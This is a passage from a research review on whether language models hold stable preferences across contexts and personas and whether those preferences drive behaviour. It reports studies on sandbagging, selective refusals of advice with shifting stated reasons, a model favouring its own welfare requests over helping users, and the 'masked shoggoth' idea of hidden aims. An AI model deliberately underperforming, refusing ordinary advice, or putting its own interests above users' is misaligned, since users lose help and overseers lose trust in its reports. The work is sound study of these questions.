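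In one experiment, models compared 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two were more factual, about democracy and life expectancy. The researchers asked each question 20 times in both option orders and kept only the choices that agreed across the two orders. For each question and each of ten pairs of contexts, they then tested whether a model's choices differed between the two contexts. This made 60 tests, or cells, per model.

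For Llama 3.3 70B, context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 cells (37%). Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30 cells (10%), and changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, did so in 8 of 150 (5%). At the usual threshold for significance, about 5% of tests come out positive by chance, so the temperature result is what we'd expect if temperature had no effect. The rewording figure is less certain because it rests on only 30 cells, but the gap between 10% and 37% is hard to attribute to chance. Across all five models, context also made a significant difference in 37% of cells.

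An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini by Francisco Kerche and colleagues concluded that the model systematically favours the Global North, meaning mostly richer countries. In the new experiment, all five models ranked northern countries higher under the neutral version than they did on average, and southern countries higher when writing a vlog script. On subjective questions, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 30B and Claude leaned towards the South overall. An audit that uses only questions with no stated task will therefore tend to overstate a model's northern bias, because such questions aren't a neutral baseline.

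### How a ranking can be stable and unstable at once

The other experiment estimated utilities for 50 outcomes, following *Utility Engineering*. The outcomes included sums of money, saving human lives in seven regions, saving animals, AI systems gaining resources, and world events such as nuclear war. A model's rankings in different contexts were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

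These figures are compatible because a high correlation still allows many reversals between closely ranked outcomes, as in the robustness checks in *Utility Engineering*. If we swap the outcomes in places 1 and 2, those in places 3 and 4, and so on down a ranking, every outcome changes rank, but the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.998. A correlation of 0.96 allows typical moves of about four places.

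An outcome counts toward the 60.8% if its rank changed significantly in at least one of ten pairs of contexts. In any single pair, 21.9% of outcomes changed rank significantly. Outcomes moved about 2.5 places on average, with the smallest moves for world events (1.4 places) and the largest for animals and human lives (about 3). Moves were 39% larger in comparisons involving the Reddit post than in the others.

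Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, using a different method from *Utility Engineering*. They set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two typical contexts, the ratios differed by a factor of 1.55.

The larger figure compares extremes, so random error alone would push it above 1. The method is also unreliable when utilities are close to zero. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0.5, so their ratio is 2. If "no change" rises by 0.25 relative to both, their utilities become 0.75 and 0.25 and the ratio becomes 3, although the gap between them hasn't changed. In the least stable 5% of pairs, the ratio changed at least tenfold for every model, probably because many of those pairs included an outcome that the model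 valued about the same as no change.

The rates for human lives are easier to interpret because the researchers compared each one with a large sum of money. The value of a life relative to $1 million or $100 million varied by a factor of about 1.9 across contexts, so a model could appear to value a life nearly twice as much in one context as in another.

### Are more capable models more sensitive to context?

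Trhlik and colleagues write that sensitivity to context appears to rise with capability, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model and Llama 3.1 8B the least. The table shows several measures of this sensitivity. Its utility columns give the share of comparisons in which an outcome's rank changed significantly, the average number of places by which ranks changed, and the median change in exchange rates.

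| Model | Country cells with a significant shift (of 60) | Significant rank changes | Average rank change | Median exchange-rate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12.0% | 2.7 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17.4% | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29.4% | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6% | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0% | 2.6 | 3.68× |

Claude had almost three times as many significant rank changes as Llama 3.1 8B, but its changes were no larger. The 70B Llama model's ranks moved only about half as far as the 8B model's, yet more of its changes were significant. A shift of the same size is easier to detect in a steadier model, as in the price comparisons by Ford and colleagues.

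Claude was steadier in the country experiment, where it made the same choice in both option orders about 86% of the time, compared with 76% for Llama 3.1 8B. Its answers shifted significantly in 14 of 20 cells on the more factual questions, but in only 19 of 40 on the subjective ones. For the other four models combined, shifts were more common on the subjective questions. One explanation is that Claude's factual answers vary so little that even a tiny effect of context is detectable.

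The rise in exchange-rate changes is better evidence for the claim, because steadier answers should make these changes smaller. But the rise might come partly from the choice of zero point. The zero point, "no change", belongs to the money category, where Claude's ranks moved most, by 4.0 places on average. In the Reddit context, Claude gave more weight to outcomes that involved debt. If its ranking of "no change" also shifted, that would have altered all its exchange rates.

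Five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The evidence does show that coherence within a context and agreement between contexts are separate properties. As models become less random, their choices in each context may fit a ranking better without the rankings becoming more alike across contexts.

### When should context change a choice?

Some effects of context are plainly faults. Japan's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether someone is writing a school essay or a Reddit post, so a model that gives a different figure in each is wrong in at least one. Reversing the order of answers on a survey is also no reason to change an opinion.

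Subjective choices within a task may reflect a model's judgement about what suits the task rather than its own preferences. A model asked which country has better vibes for a vlog may be choosing the country that would make a better video, much as a travel writer might recommend different places to different readers. Claude's greater weight on debt in Reddit posts could likewise reflect a judgement about what people discuss there. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants. Moore and colleagues say inconsistency can even be useful, for example when a model has to represent a varied population of users.

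Such choices can still be coherent if we treat the context as part of the outcome. "Peru, for a vlog" and "Peru, for a news article" are then different options, and a single ranking can include both. But if every change of context creates a new option, no choices could count as inconsistent. The context should therefore count only when it gives a reason to value the outcome differently. A vlog's audience may be a reason to feature a different country, but it's hard to see why it would change how a model weighs deaths in one region against deaths in another.

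If a model made real trades, such differences would also expose it to a money pump. Suppose it values one unit of Y at two units of X in one context and at four in another. A trader could buy Y from the model for slightly more than two X in the first context and sell it back for slightly less than four in the second. The model would have its Y back but nearly two fewer units of X, even though its preferences were coherent within each context.

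Who is asking can affect a model's choices as much as the task does. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic describes a test in which its models chose between Anthropic making a change that Mythos Preview had requested for its own welfare and the model doing something mildly helpful, such as saving a user several hours. When asked plainly, Mythos Preview chose the welfare change 59% of the time. When told at the start that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, it chose the change 83% or 91% of the time (the card gives both figures).

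Rewording had much less effect than changing the apparent questioner, which produced large shifts. Anthropic asked each question 30 times within a given framing, varying the wording and the order of the options, and Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. Anthropic found that its more recent models were the most consistent by this measure.

It isn't clear whether those shifts are a fault. People often speak more openly to someone whose job is to help them, so the welfare team's question might bring out a preference that the plain question doesn't. Or the model might infer from the question which answer the questioner hopes for, and give it. The choice rates can't show which explanation is right.

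Other framings of the same test don't clearly show that stronger models are more sensitive to framing. When the question warned that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare, the rate was 43 percentage points higher than with the plain question for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 17 points higher for the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The increase for Mythos Preview, the strongest of the three, was between those two. The commentary *fable and mythos model welfare* describes Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, as reasonably robust to framing in interviews about its welfare, but less so than Opus 4.8.

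Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to choose between tasks under several framings. Its rankings stayed fairly similar when the question was more casual or asked which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. But its ranking of the most helpful tasks had a correlation of only 0.48 with its ranking of the ones it preferred. A task can be helpful without being appealing, so this difference isn't a sign of incoherence. But a small change in wording can turn one question into another, and researchers who treat the two as paraphrases will mistake the difference for an unstable preference.

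## Does a model have one set of preferences or a different set for each persona?

By default, a chatbot answers as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make it answer as a different character, or persona, such as a mathematician, a pirate or a sadist. Most of the experiments so far tested only the default persona, so a coherent ranking in their results could belong to the model as a whole or only to that persona.

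### A simulator or a single evaluator

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. In their example, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and then asks what it was. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers, because it never settled on one. They argue that it doesn't settle on one character either, and that the conversation only narrows the range of characters it could be playing. On this view, a character can appear to have preferences, but the simulator has none of its own.

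That paper is mainly about models before post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training selects and refines one character, the assistant, whose traits largely determine how a chatbot behaves. They are unsure whether anything else in the model has aims, and describe a range of views. On the "operating system" view, the model only runs its characters. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has its own aims and plays the assistant to serve them. On the intermediate "router" view, a simple mechanism switches between characters in a way that serves some goal, such as keeping users engaged, even if none of the characters has that goal.

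If a model only simulates characters, its preferences should change as much as each new character requires, and the assistant's preferences shouldn't affect text that isn't in the assistant's voice. If a single evaluator underlies every character, some common ranking should persist across characters and shift all their choices in the same direction. An evaluator that always played its characters faithfully couldn't be detected from their choices, which is one reason to examine the model's internals as well.

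### Reading utilities from inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a formula that turns this list into a single score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that the scores match a known quantity, such as fitted utility, as closely as possible on some examples. They then test the formula on new ones.

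A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about utility in a simple form, but not that the model uses this information to choose. The probe may not even be detecting a valuation. If a model likes maths problems, a probe that only recognises maths will predict its utilities quite well.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility, and tested how well the predictions accounted for the model's choices. Accuracy at the best layer rose with scale and approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. They conclude that models contain representations of utility. But larger models also represent the content of a sentence better, and their more consistent choices give the probe less noisy utilities to learn from. Both could contribute to the rise in accuracy.

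*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate how much a model values a task from what the task is about. The researchers used Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, with a pool of 6,000 tasks that included real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. Each model saw two tasks at a time and chose one to complete. The researchers fitted utilities to these choices, trained a probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

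On held-out tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. For comparison, they trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of text as numbers. This probe did worse for both models, especially on topics left out of training. The model's own activations therefore contain information about its preferences that the encoder's output lacks.

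### The same task under a different persona

Changing the persona while keeping the task fixed is a better test because the task's content can't explain a change in the score. Gilg and colleagues wrote a prompt for an "evil" persona who enjoys suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless versions on the same topics, supplied a reply that carried out each task, and scored it with the probe they had trained on the default assistant.

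On average, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones under the assistant persona but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's probe, given the same conversations, scored harmful tasks lower under both personas (by 3.23 under the assistant and 1.01 under the evil persona). So the activations that mark a task as attractive to the assistant also seem to mark harmful tasks as attractive to the evil persona.

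This clear reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse. In a subtler test, which worked on both models, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from finding talks on AI dull to finding them fascinating. The task that matched the changed interest came first among 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

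Gilg and colleagues tested whether these activations affect choices by altering them. They added the probe's weights, scaled to a chosen strength, to the activations for one task and subtracted them from those for the other. As the strength went from its most negative to its most positive value, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. Using a random vector of the same size instead had no effect.

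The assistant's probe also controlled the choices of six other personas, with an average rise from about 5% to 95%. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the probe's direction doesn't just strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. But the same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from one model.

### Shared machinery without shared values

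Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of seven personas in Gemma, including the assistant, a mathematician and a slacker. No two sets of preferences correlated above 0.51. Trhlik and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings in different deployment contexts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Gilg and colleagues chose personas that differed from one another, but they suggest that assigning a model a persona can change its preferences far more than changing its deployment context does.

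The assistant's preferences and the evil persona's correlated at −0.15. But when the researchers applied the probe trained on the assistant to activations from the evil persona, its scores correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences. If the probe always predicted what the assistant would like, that correlation should have been about −0.15. In all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona, the probe did better than the similarity between the two sets of preferences would suggest.

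A correlation of 0.24 is weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Across 30 combinations of training and active personas that excluded the assistant, the probes' scores also correlated more strongly with the preferences of the training persona (0.67) than with those of the active persona (0.43). The personas seem to represent their preferences through a mechanism that is partly shared and partly specific to each one.

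Gemma seems to mark attractive tasks in partly the same way whichever persona is active, but it marks different tasks for different personas. Personas can share a mechanism without sharing values, just as two people can mean the same thing by "good" and still disagree about which things are good. A shared mechanism is not enough for the single-evaluator picture, which requires a ranking that persists behind every persona.

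Gilg and colleagues looked for such a ranking by taking the probes' scores and removing what the preferences of the training and test personas could explain. If the assistant's preferences underlay every persona's, the remainder should have resembled the assistant's preferences most. It resembled the mathematician's slightly more than the assistant's, and those of two other personas about as much as the assistant's. The researchers conclude that there is no clear preference common to all personas. Their test could still miss a common ranking that resembled none of the seven personas' preferences.

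The results were less consistent for personas created by training instead of a prompt. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to behave as a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the assistant's preferences at 0.05, though each probe worked well on its own persona. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe beat the similarity baseline for all eleven trained characters. The researchers suggest that larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate. If so, each persona could become more coherent with scale while the model as a whole did not. But the two tests also differed in architecture and training data, so size may not explain the difference.

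### How closely do preferences follow the assigned character?

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured how well models adopt preferences that a prompt assigns to them. They wrote 24 profiles with different attitudes to money, inequality and the environment. Three models then played three games in which these concerns conflicted, such as deciding how much to take from a shared resource. The researchers assumed that each persona values an outcome, apart from a scaling factor, at

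U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the persona's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weight m measures concern for money, a is the share of that concern given to the partner, q is dislike of inequality and e is concern for the environment. For example, a purely selfish profile has m = 1 and the other weights at 0. The researchers estimated the weights from the model's choices, allowing for short-sighted planning and random lapses.

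The estimated weights correlated strongly with the assigned ones, at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in a separate set of one-off choices. Overall, the correlation was 0.90 for Qwen 3.8 27B, 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.85 for Muse Glimmer 30B. Of the three, Gemma followed its profiles most closely in the games but least closely in the one-off choices. The models are similar in size, so comparing them can't show whether larger models follow assigned preferences better.

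Many profiles had extreme weights, which are easier to tell apart and help produce high correlations. Finer differences often disappeared. Profiles that gave money a weight of one third produced almost the same average estimate in the games as profiles that gave it one half, 0.47 and 0.48. When Abels and colleagues told a model to care only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss but 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

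If an evaluator behind the personas had its own view of money or the environment, it should pull every persona in the same direction. Instead, models gave the environment too much weight in the collective-loss game and the one-off choices, and too little in the shared-resource game. They gave money too much weight in the games and too little in the one-off choices. Because these departures changed direction with the setting, they are hard to reconcile with a strong, fixed preference behind the personas, at least about money or the environment.

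### Does the assistant's stability belong to the model?

When a prompt assigns no persona, a model answers every question as the same assistant. If that character has stable preferences, the answers will fit a single ranking, even if the model's answers could fit a different ranking under another persona. Part of the increase in coherence with scale might therefore come from larger models playing the assistant more consistently.

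In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly post-training fixes this character. They prompted three models to play 275 roles and compared the average activations for each. The roles varied most along an axis from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant near the professional end. They found nearly the same pattern in a version of Gemma without post-training, which suggests that post-training mostly selects from characters the model has already learned.

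In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to this persona. They didn't measure preferences, but their results suggest that experiments using short, well-defined questions may make a model's preferences look more stable than they are in long conversations, because such questions keep the model in its default persona.

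Further training can also change what the assistant prefers. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 short stories about people helping others. In one set, the helper's body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets, although they never said so and still gave good advice. After training on these stories, the assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often. The researchers also found that the assistant picks up traits more readily from characters who resemble it.

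All this fits a simulator with one well-practised character, but the result of a test in which the assistant isn't speaking fits less easily. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message saying that a coin toss would decide which of two tasks to request, and stopped it just before the user reported the result. In one example, heads meant a probability problem about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the same model before post-training typically treated the coin as fair.

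Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations. The model itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, it may predict that stories will turn out as the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may carry over to the other characters the model plays. Only the first implies an evaluator separate from the assistant.

In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on open-weight models, balancing the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin. Before post-training, the models showed little or no bias. Afterwards, most favoured the harmless task, and the bias generally grew with size within each family. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 54%, compared with 79% for Gemma 3 27B. But the figure fell from 83% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 79% for the 32B version.

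Size alone doesn't produce this bias. It appeared in one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse chat replies, but never in another of the same size trained on pairs of strong and weak reasoning. The bias also changed with the assistant's character. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports or finance, Llama 3.1 8B favoured the harmful outcome, although the users in the training data made only ordinary requests. The same kind of training weakened the bias in two larger Qwen models but didn't reverse it.

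Nguyen concludes that these results can't show whether the character is leaking or the model has acquired preferences of its own, and proposes running the test on models trained to play other characters. A bias that always matched the new character's preferences would support leakage, but such training might also give the model itself new preferences. Assigning the character in a prompt would avoid this problem, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If the coin favoured harmful tasks whenever the prompt described an evil assistant, the bias would belong to the character. If the coin still favoured harmless tasks while the evil assistant chose harmful ones, that would be evidence of a preference outside the persona.

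## Do the measured preferences guide what models do?

A model's preference ranking matters for safety mainly if it affects what the model does, whether the ranking belongs to the whole model or only to its assistant persona. A model could compare outcomes consistently whenever someone asks, but the ranking might have no effect on anything else it writes.

The main evidence that rankings do guide decisions comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire, and checked whether each model named the option it had given the highest utility. Models with higher MMLU scores did so more often, and the largest models did so on more than 60% of questions. If a question had ten possible answers, guessing would succeed only 10% of the time.

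Critics in an online discussion objected that a model naming a painting is still stating a preference rather than acting on it. They said the result shows only that a model answers two versions of the same question similarly, and that people's stated preferences often differ from what they do. A defender replied that a language model can act only by producing text. When developers turn a model into an agent, they ask it what to do next and have a program carry out the answer.

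Text can be an action, as the defender says, but an agent usually decides what to do in the middle of a task that someone else has set, whereas the museum question asks directly for a preference. A model might also name the museum's most celebrated painting in both formats because its training text praises that painting most. Wang and colleagues made each model carry out the tasks it chose, but they still asked it which task it preferred. A stronger test would measure utilities with one set of questions, then look for their effects in a task where nobody asks about preferences.

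### Does a preferred outcome make a model try harder?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a test of this kind on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 9B. They first estimated each model's utilities for saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting different policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. Some of the rankings were probably unintended. For example, Ackerman's post about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe.

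The researchers then told each model that it was entering a writing competition and that, if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as a conservation project expected to save 60 giant pandas. Each model did the same assignment twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. The assignments were persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and Chinese-to-English translations. Three language models compared the two pieces without seeing the promised outcomes, and the majority decided which was better.

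Across 8,400 comparisons, the pieces written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). They should have won well over half if those outcomes had motivated the models. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The table compares this result with three other changes to the prompt and gives the win rate for the version named first.

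| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

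The appeal for effort was an instruction to take maximum care and not settle for adequate work. Its success shows that the models could write better than they did by default and that the judges could tell. The competition prompts do not seem to have already pushed the models to their limit, since pieces written for high-ranked outcomes did no better (48.6%) than pieces written with the ordinary prompt from the effort test, which the appeal had easily beaten.

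The prompts for harmful causes, such as developing bioweapons that target ethnic groups, used the same competition wording. Models wrote worse for these causes than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. So the models don't ignore what the sponsor will fund.

The stakes weren't obviously too small, either. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't raise the win rate, and models wrote no better to save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays also made no difference. Preferred outcomes could still have a slight effect, but the confidence interval suggests it is at most about four percentage points, compared with 27 for the appeal.

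The harmful causes also complicate the conclusion, because they show that an outcome can affect how well a model writes. Ackerman's post mentions a related exception, which is that the preferred side won significantly more often in the pairs with the largest utility gaps. All these pairs involved policies, and the effect seems to come from worse writing for disliked policies rather than better writing for liked ones. Measured utilities may therefore predict behaviour near the bottom of a ranking, where training to avoid harm is likely to have an effect, but not near the top.

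A commenter on the post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful causes changed the writing even though they appeared in the same prompts, and that in their written reasoning, models more often accepted the scenario than questioned it. The reasoning is useful evidence, but the effect of harmful causes is less convincing, because a model trained to avoid assisting with bioweapons might react to the word whether or not it believed the sponsor was real.

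A model might also believe the promise but not treat effort as the way to obtain the outcome. The prompt told models to focus solely on the essay topic, which could discourage them from considering the prize. The appeal for effort doesn't rule out either explanation, because it is an instruction and developers train models to follow instructions. The tests show that the quality of the writing can change, but not that a reward could change it, since no promised reward improved it. The tests also didn't include people, who might not write a better essay for pandas than for cockroaches.

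Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of preferences that motivate a model. In a post, Ackerman goes further, saying that seemingly misaligned preferences are likely not a safety concern. That doesn't follow from a result about effort alone, because a preference could affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works.

### Advice, refusals and performance

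Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested both kinds of effect in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They used five leading models, which they don't name, and 72 possible donation recipients. Each model chose between the recipients in every possible pair and also ranked half of the recipients in a single list. The two methods gave similar orders, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

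In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. All five models' advice followed their preferences closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the models gave more to the ones they preferred, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91.

This is strong evidence that preferences predict advice, but asking for advice is close to asking for the preference again. The advice matched the models' pairwise choices slightly better than the models' direct rankings did. A model that rates one charity as doing more good than another may prefer and recommend it without the preference causing the recommendation. For the user, though, the cause may matter less than the fact that the model's ranking predicts where the money goes.

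Models also refused to give advice more often when a choice involved recipients they ranked low (0.57 to 0.83). In three of the models, the stated reasons changed too. When these models refused in cases involving their highest-ranked recipients, they called the decision personal 96% to 99% of the time. For their lowest-ranked recipients, they did so 51% to 61% of the time and claimed neutrality more often. These patterns are harder to explain as the result of asking the same question twice. But a model might treat a controversial recipient cautiously, and therefore both rank it low and refuse to discuss it.

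To test whether preferences affect performance, the researchers told models that a user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a particular recipient. The models then answered questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy. One tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and two showed no clear relationship.

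The differences in accuracy behind those correlations were small. The model with the stronger correlation answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipient and 89.5% for its most preferred. Each recipient's accuracy was based on thousands of questions, so there was little random variation and even a tiny effect could show up. Refusals on this task were also mixed. One model refused more often when a disliked recipient would benefit, another refused more often for preferred ones, and two never refused.

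The researchers then tried harder tasks that required tool use: 53 from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Each model's performance did not differ significantly between its five favourite recipients and its five least favourite. With so few tasks and recipients, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may override preferences when a model is working for a user, or that the preferences are shallow associations that have little effect on behaviour. The tasks also differ, since a reading question has a right answer while a request for advice leaves the choice to the model. Together with the writing experiment, these results give more reason to worry about biased advice than about sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). But Slama and colleagues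 kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and didn't look for hidden plans, so they can't rule out more strategic behaviour.

### Do models choose as they say they would?

Other studies compare a model's stated principles or priorities with the choices it makes in situations described to it. Researchers often call these choices revealed preferences in the looser sense, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does in its review of the field.

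In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked each question in ten wordings to measure how often a model favoured a principle. They then put the model in several specific scenarios, such as controlling a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else, and measured how often its choices followed the same principle. If a model endorsed the sacrifice in 90% of the wordings but chose it in 50% of the scenarios, the deviation would be 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

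Some of these deviations aren't contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing partners, while in the matching scenario the model is told that it is Peter and asked which of two women he likes. A belief about people in general doesn't commit Peter to either choice. Some of the car scenarios also change the numbers, so that swerving kills two people instead of one. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios are hypothetical and don't involve choices a model would plausibly think it was facing. The study is evidence that models' general statements don't reliably predict their answers about particular cases. It is weaker evidence that models act against their preferences.

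Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used medical decisions under uncertainty. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they estimated how costly each model treated three things: a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are

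- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed disease
- defer: cost of deferral.

Suppose the three penalties are 1, 4 and 0.5. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At p = 0.6, the expected penalty for diagnosing is only 0.4, so it should diagnose.

The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. For DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, the costs estimated from decisions matched 61% to 82% of those decisions, while the costs the models reported matched 24% to 60%. This comparison favours the estimated costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. For Llama, the best self-report did almost as well as the estimate (60.4% compared with 61.3%). In some settings, models deferred nearly every time, which made their decisions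 easy to match.

The estimated costs also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added a probability to the question, models followed a single set of costs much more consistently, in 85% to 100% of cases, but the costs changed and the relative cost of deferral rose. When the researchers told models which costs to use, decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but GPT-5's shifted in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The preferences that Yamin and colleagues count as revealed are therefore patterns in decisions about written cases, and they can change with how the case is written.

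In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two invented drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They estimated from each model's choices how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights, which they treat as revealed priorities, predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. But models named the attribute with the largest estimated influence as the most important only 61.0% of the time.

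Some of the mismatches were close calls between two influential attributes. To compare the weights with the model's own explanation, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the question in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. A model's choices can therefore follow a fairly regular pattern that the model only partly describes.

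None of these three studies tests whether rankings like those in *Utility Engineering* predict behaviour, because they compare a model's choices with its own account of its principles or priorities. Abels and colleagues came closer to such a test in their experiment with assigned profiles. They used weights estimated from one-off choices to predict the outcomes of each game's final round, when the model had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own earnings, while the errors for its partner's earnings and the environment varied with the game and the model. Preferences estimated from choices in one setting therefore only imperfectly predict choices in another.

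### Does the link strengthen with scale?

Of these experiments, only the free-form test by Mazeika and colleagues reports a trend across many models. But this trend, like the fall in cycles, could result from answers becoming less random, even if preferences gain no influence over behaviour.

Zhou and Ackerman found no effect in any of their models, but they left out the strongest ones because of the expense and didn't analyse their results by size. Yamin and colleagues' two versions of GPT-5 differ in how much they reason, not in size. With more reasoning, the share of GPT-5's decisions that matched its reported costs rose from 24% to 58%, while the share that matched the estimated costs fell from 82% to 75%.

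In Freedman and Toni's results, GPT-5-mini named the attribute that most influenced its choices more often than the smaller GPT-5-nano did, for all three kinds of product and with or without extended reasoning. The averages were about 74% and 56%. This suggests that larger models may describe their own choices more accurately, but two models can't establish a trend. Describing a priority accurately also isn't the same as working towards an outcome.

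Slama and colleagues say it is still unclear whether models act on their preferences more as they get larger. More coherent preferences might have more influence on behaviour, or larger models might rank outcomes more consistently without acting on the ranking any more than smaller ones do. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the effect of preferences on advice, refusals and performance in several sizes of the same model, and check whether that effect grows by more than would be expected from the fall in noise alone.

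## Do larger models fail in more consistent ways?

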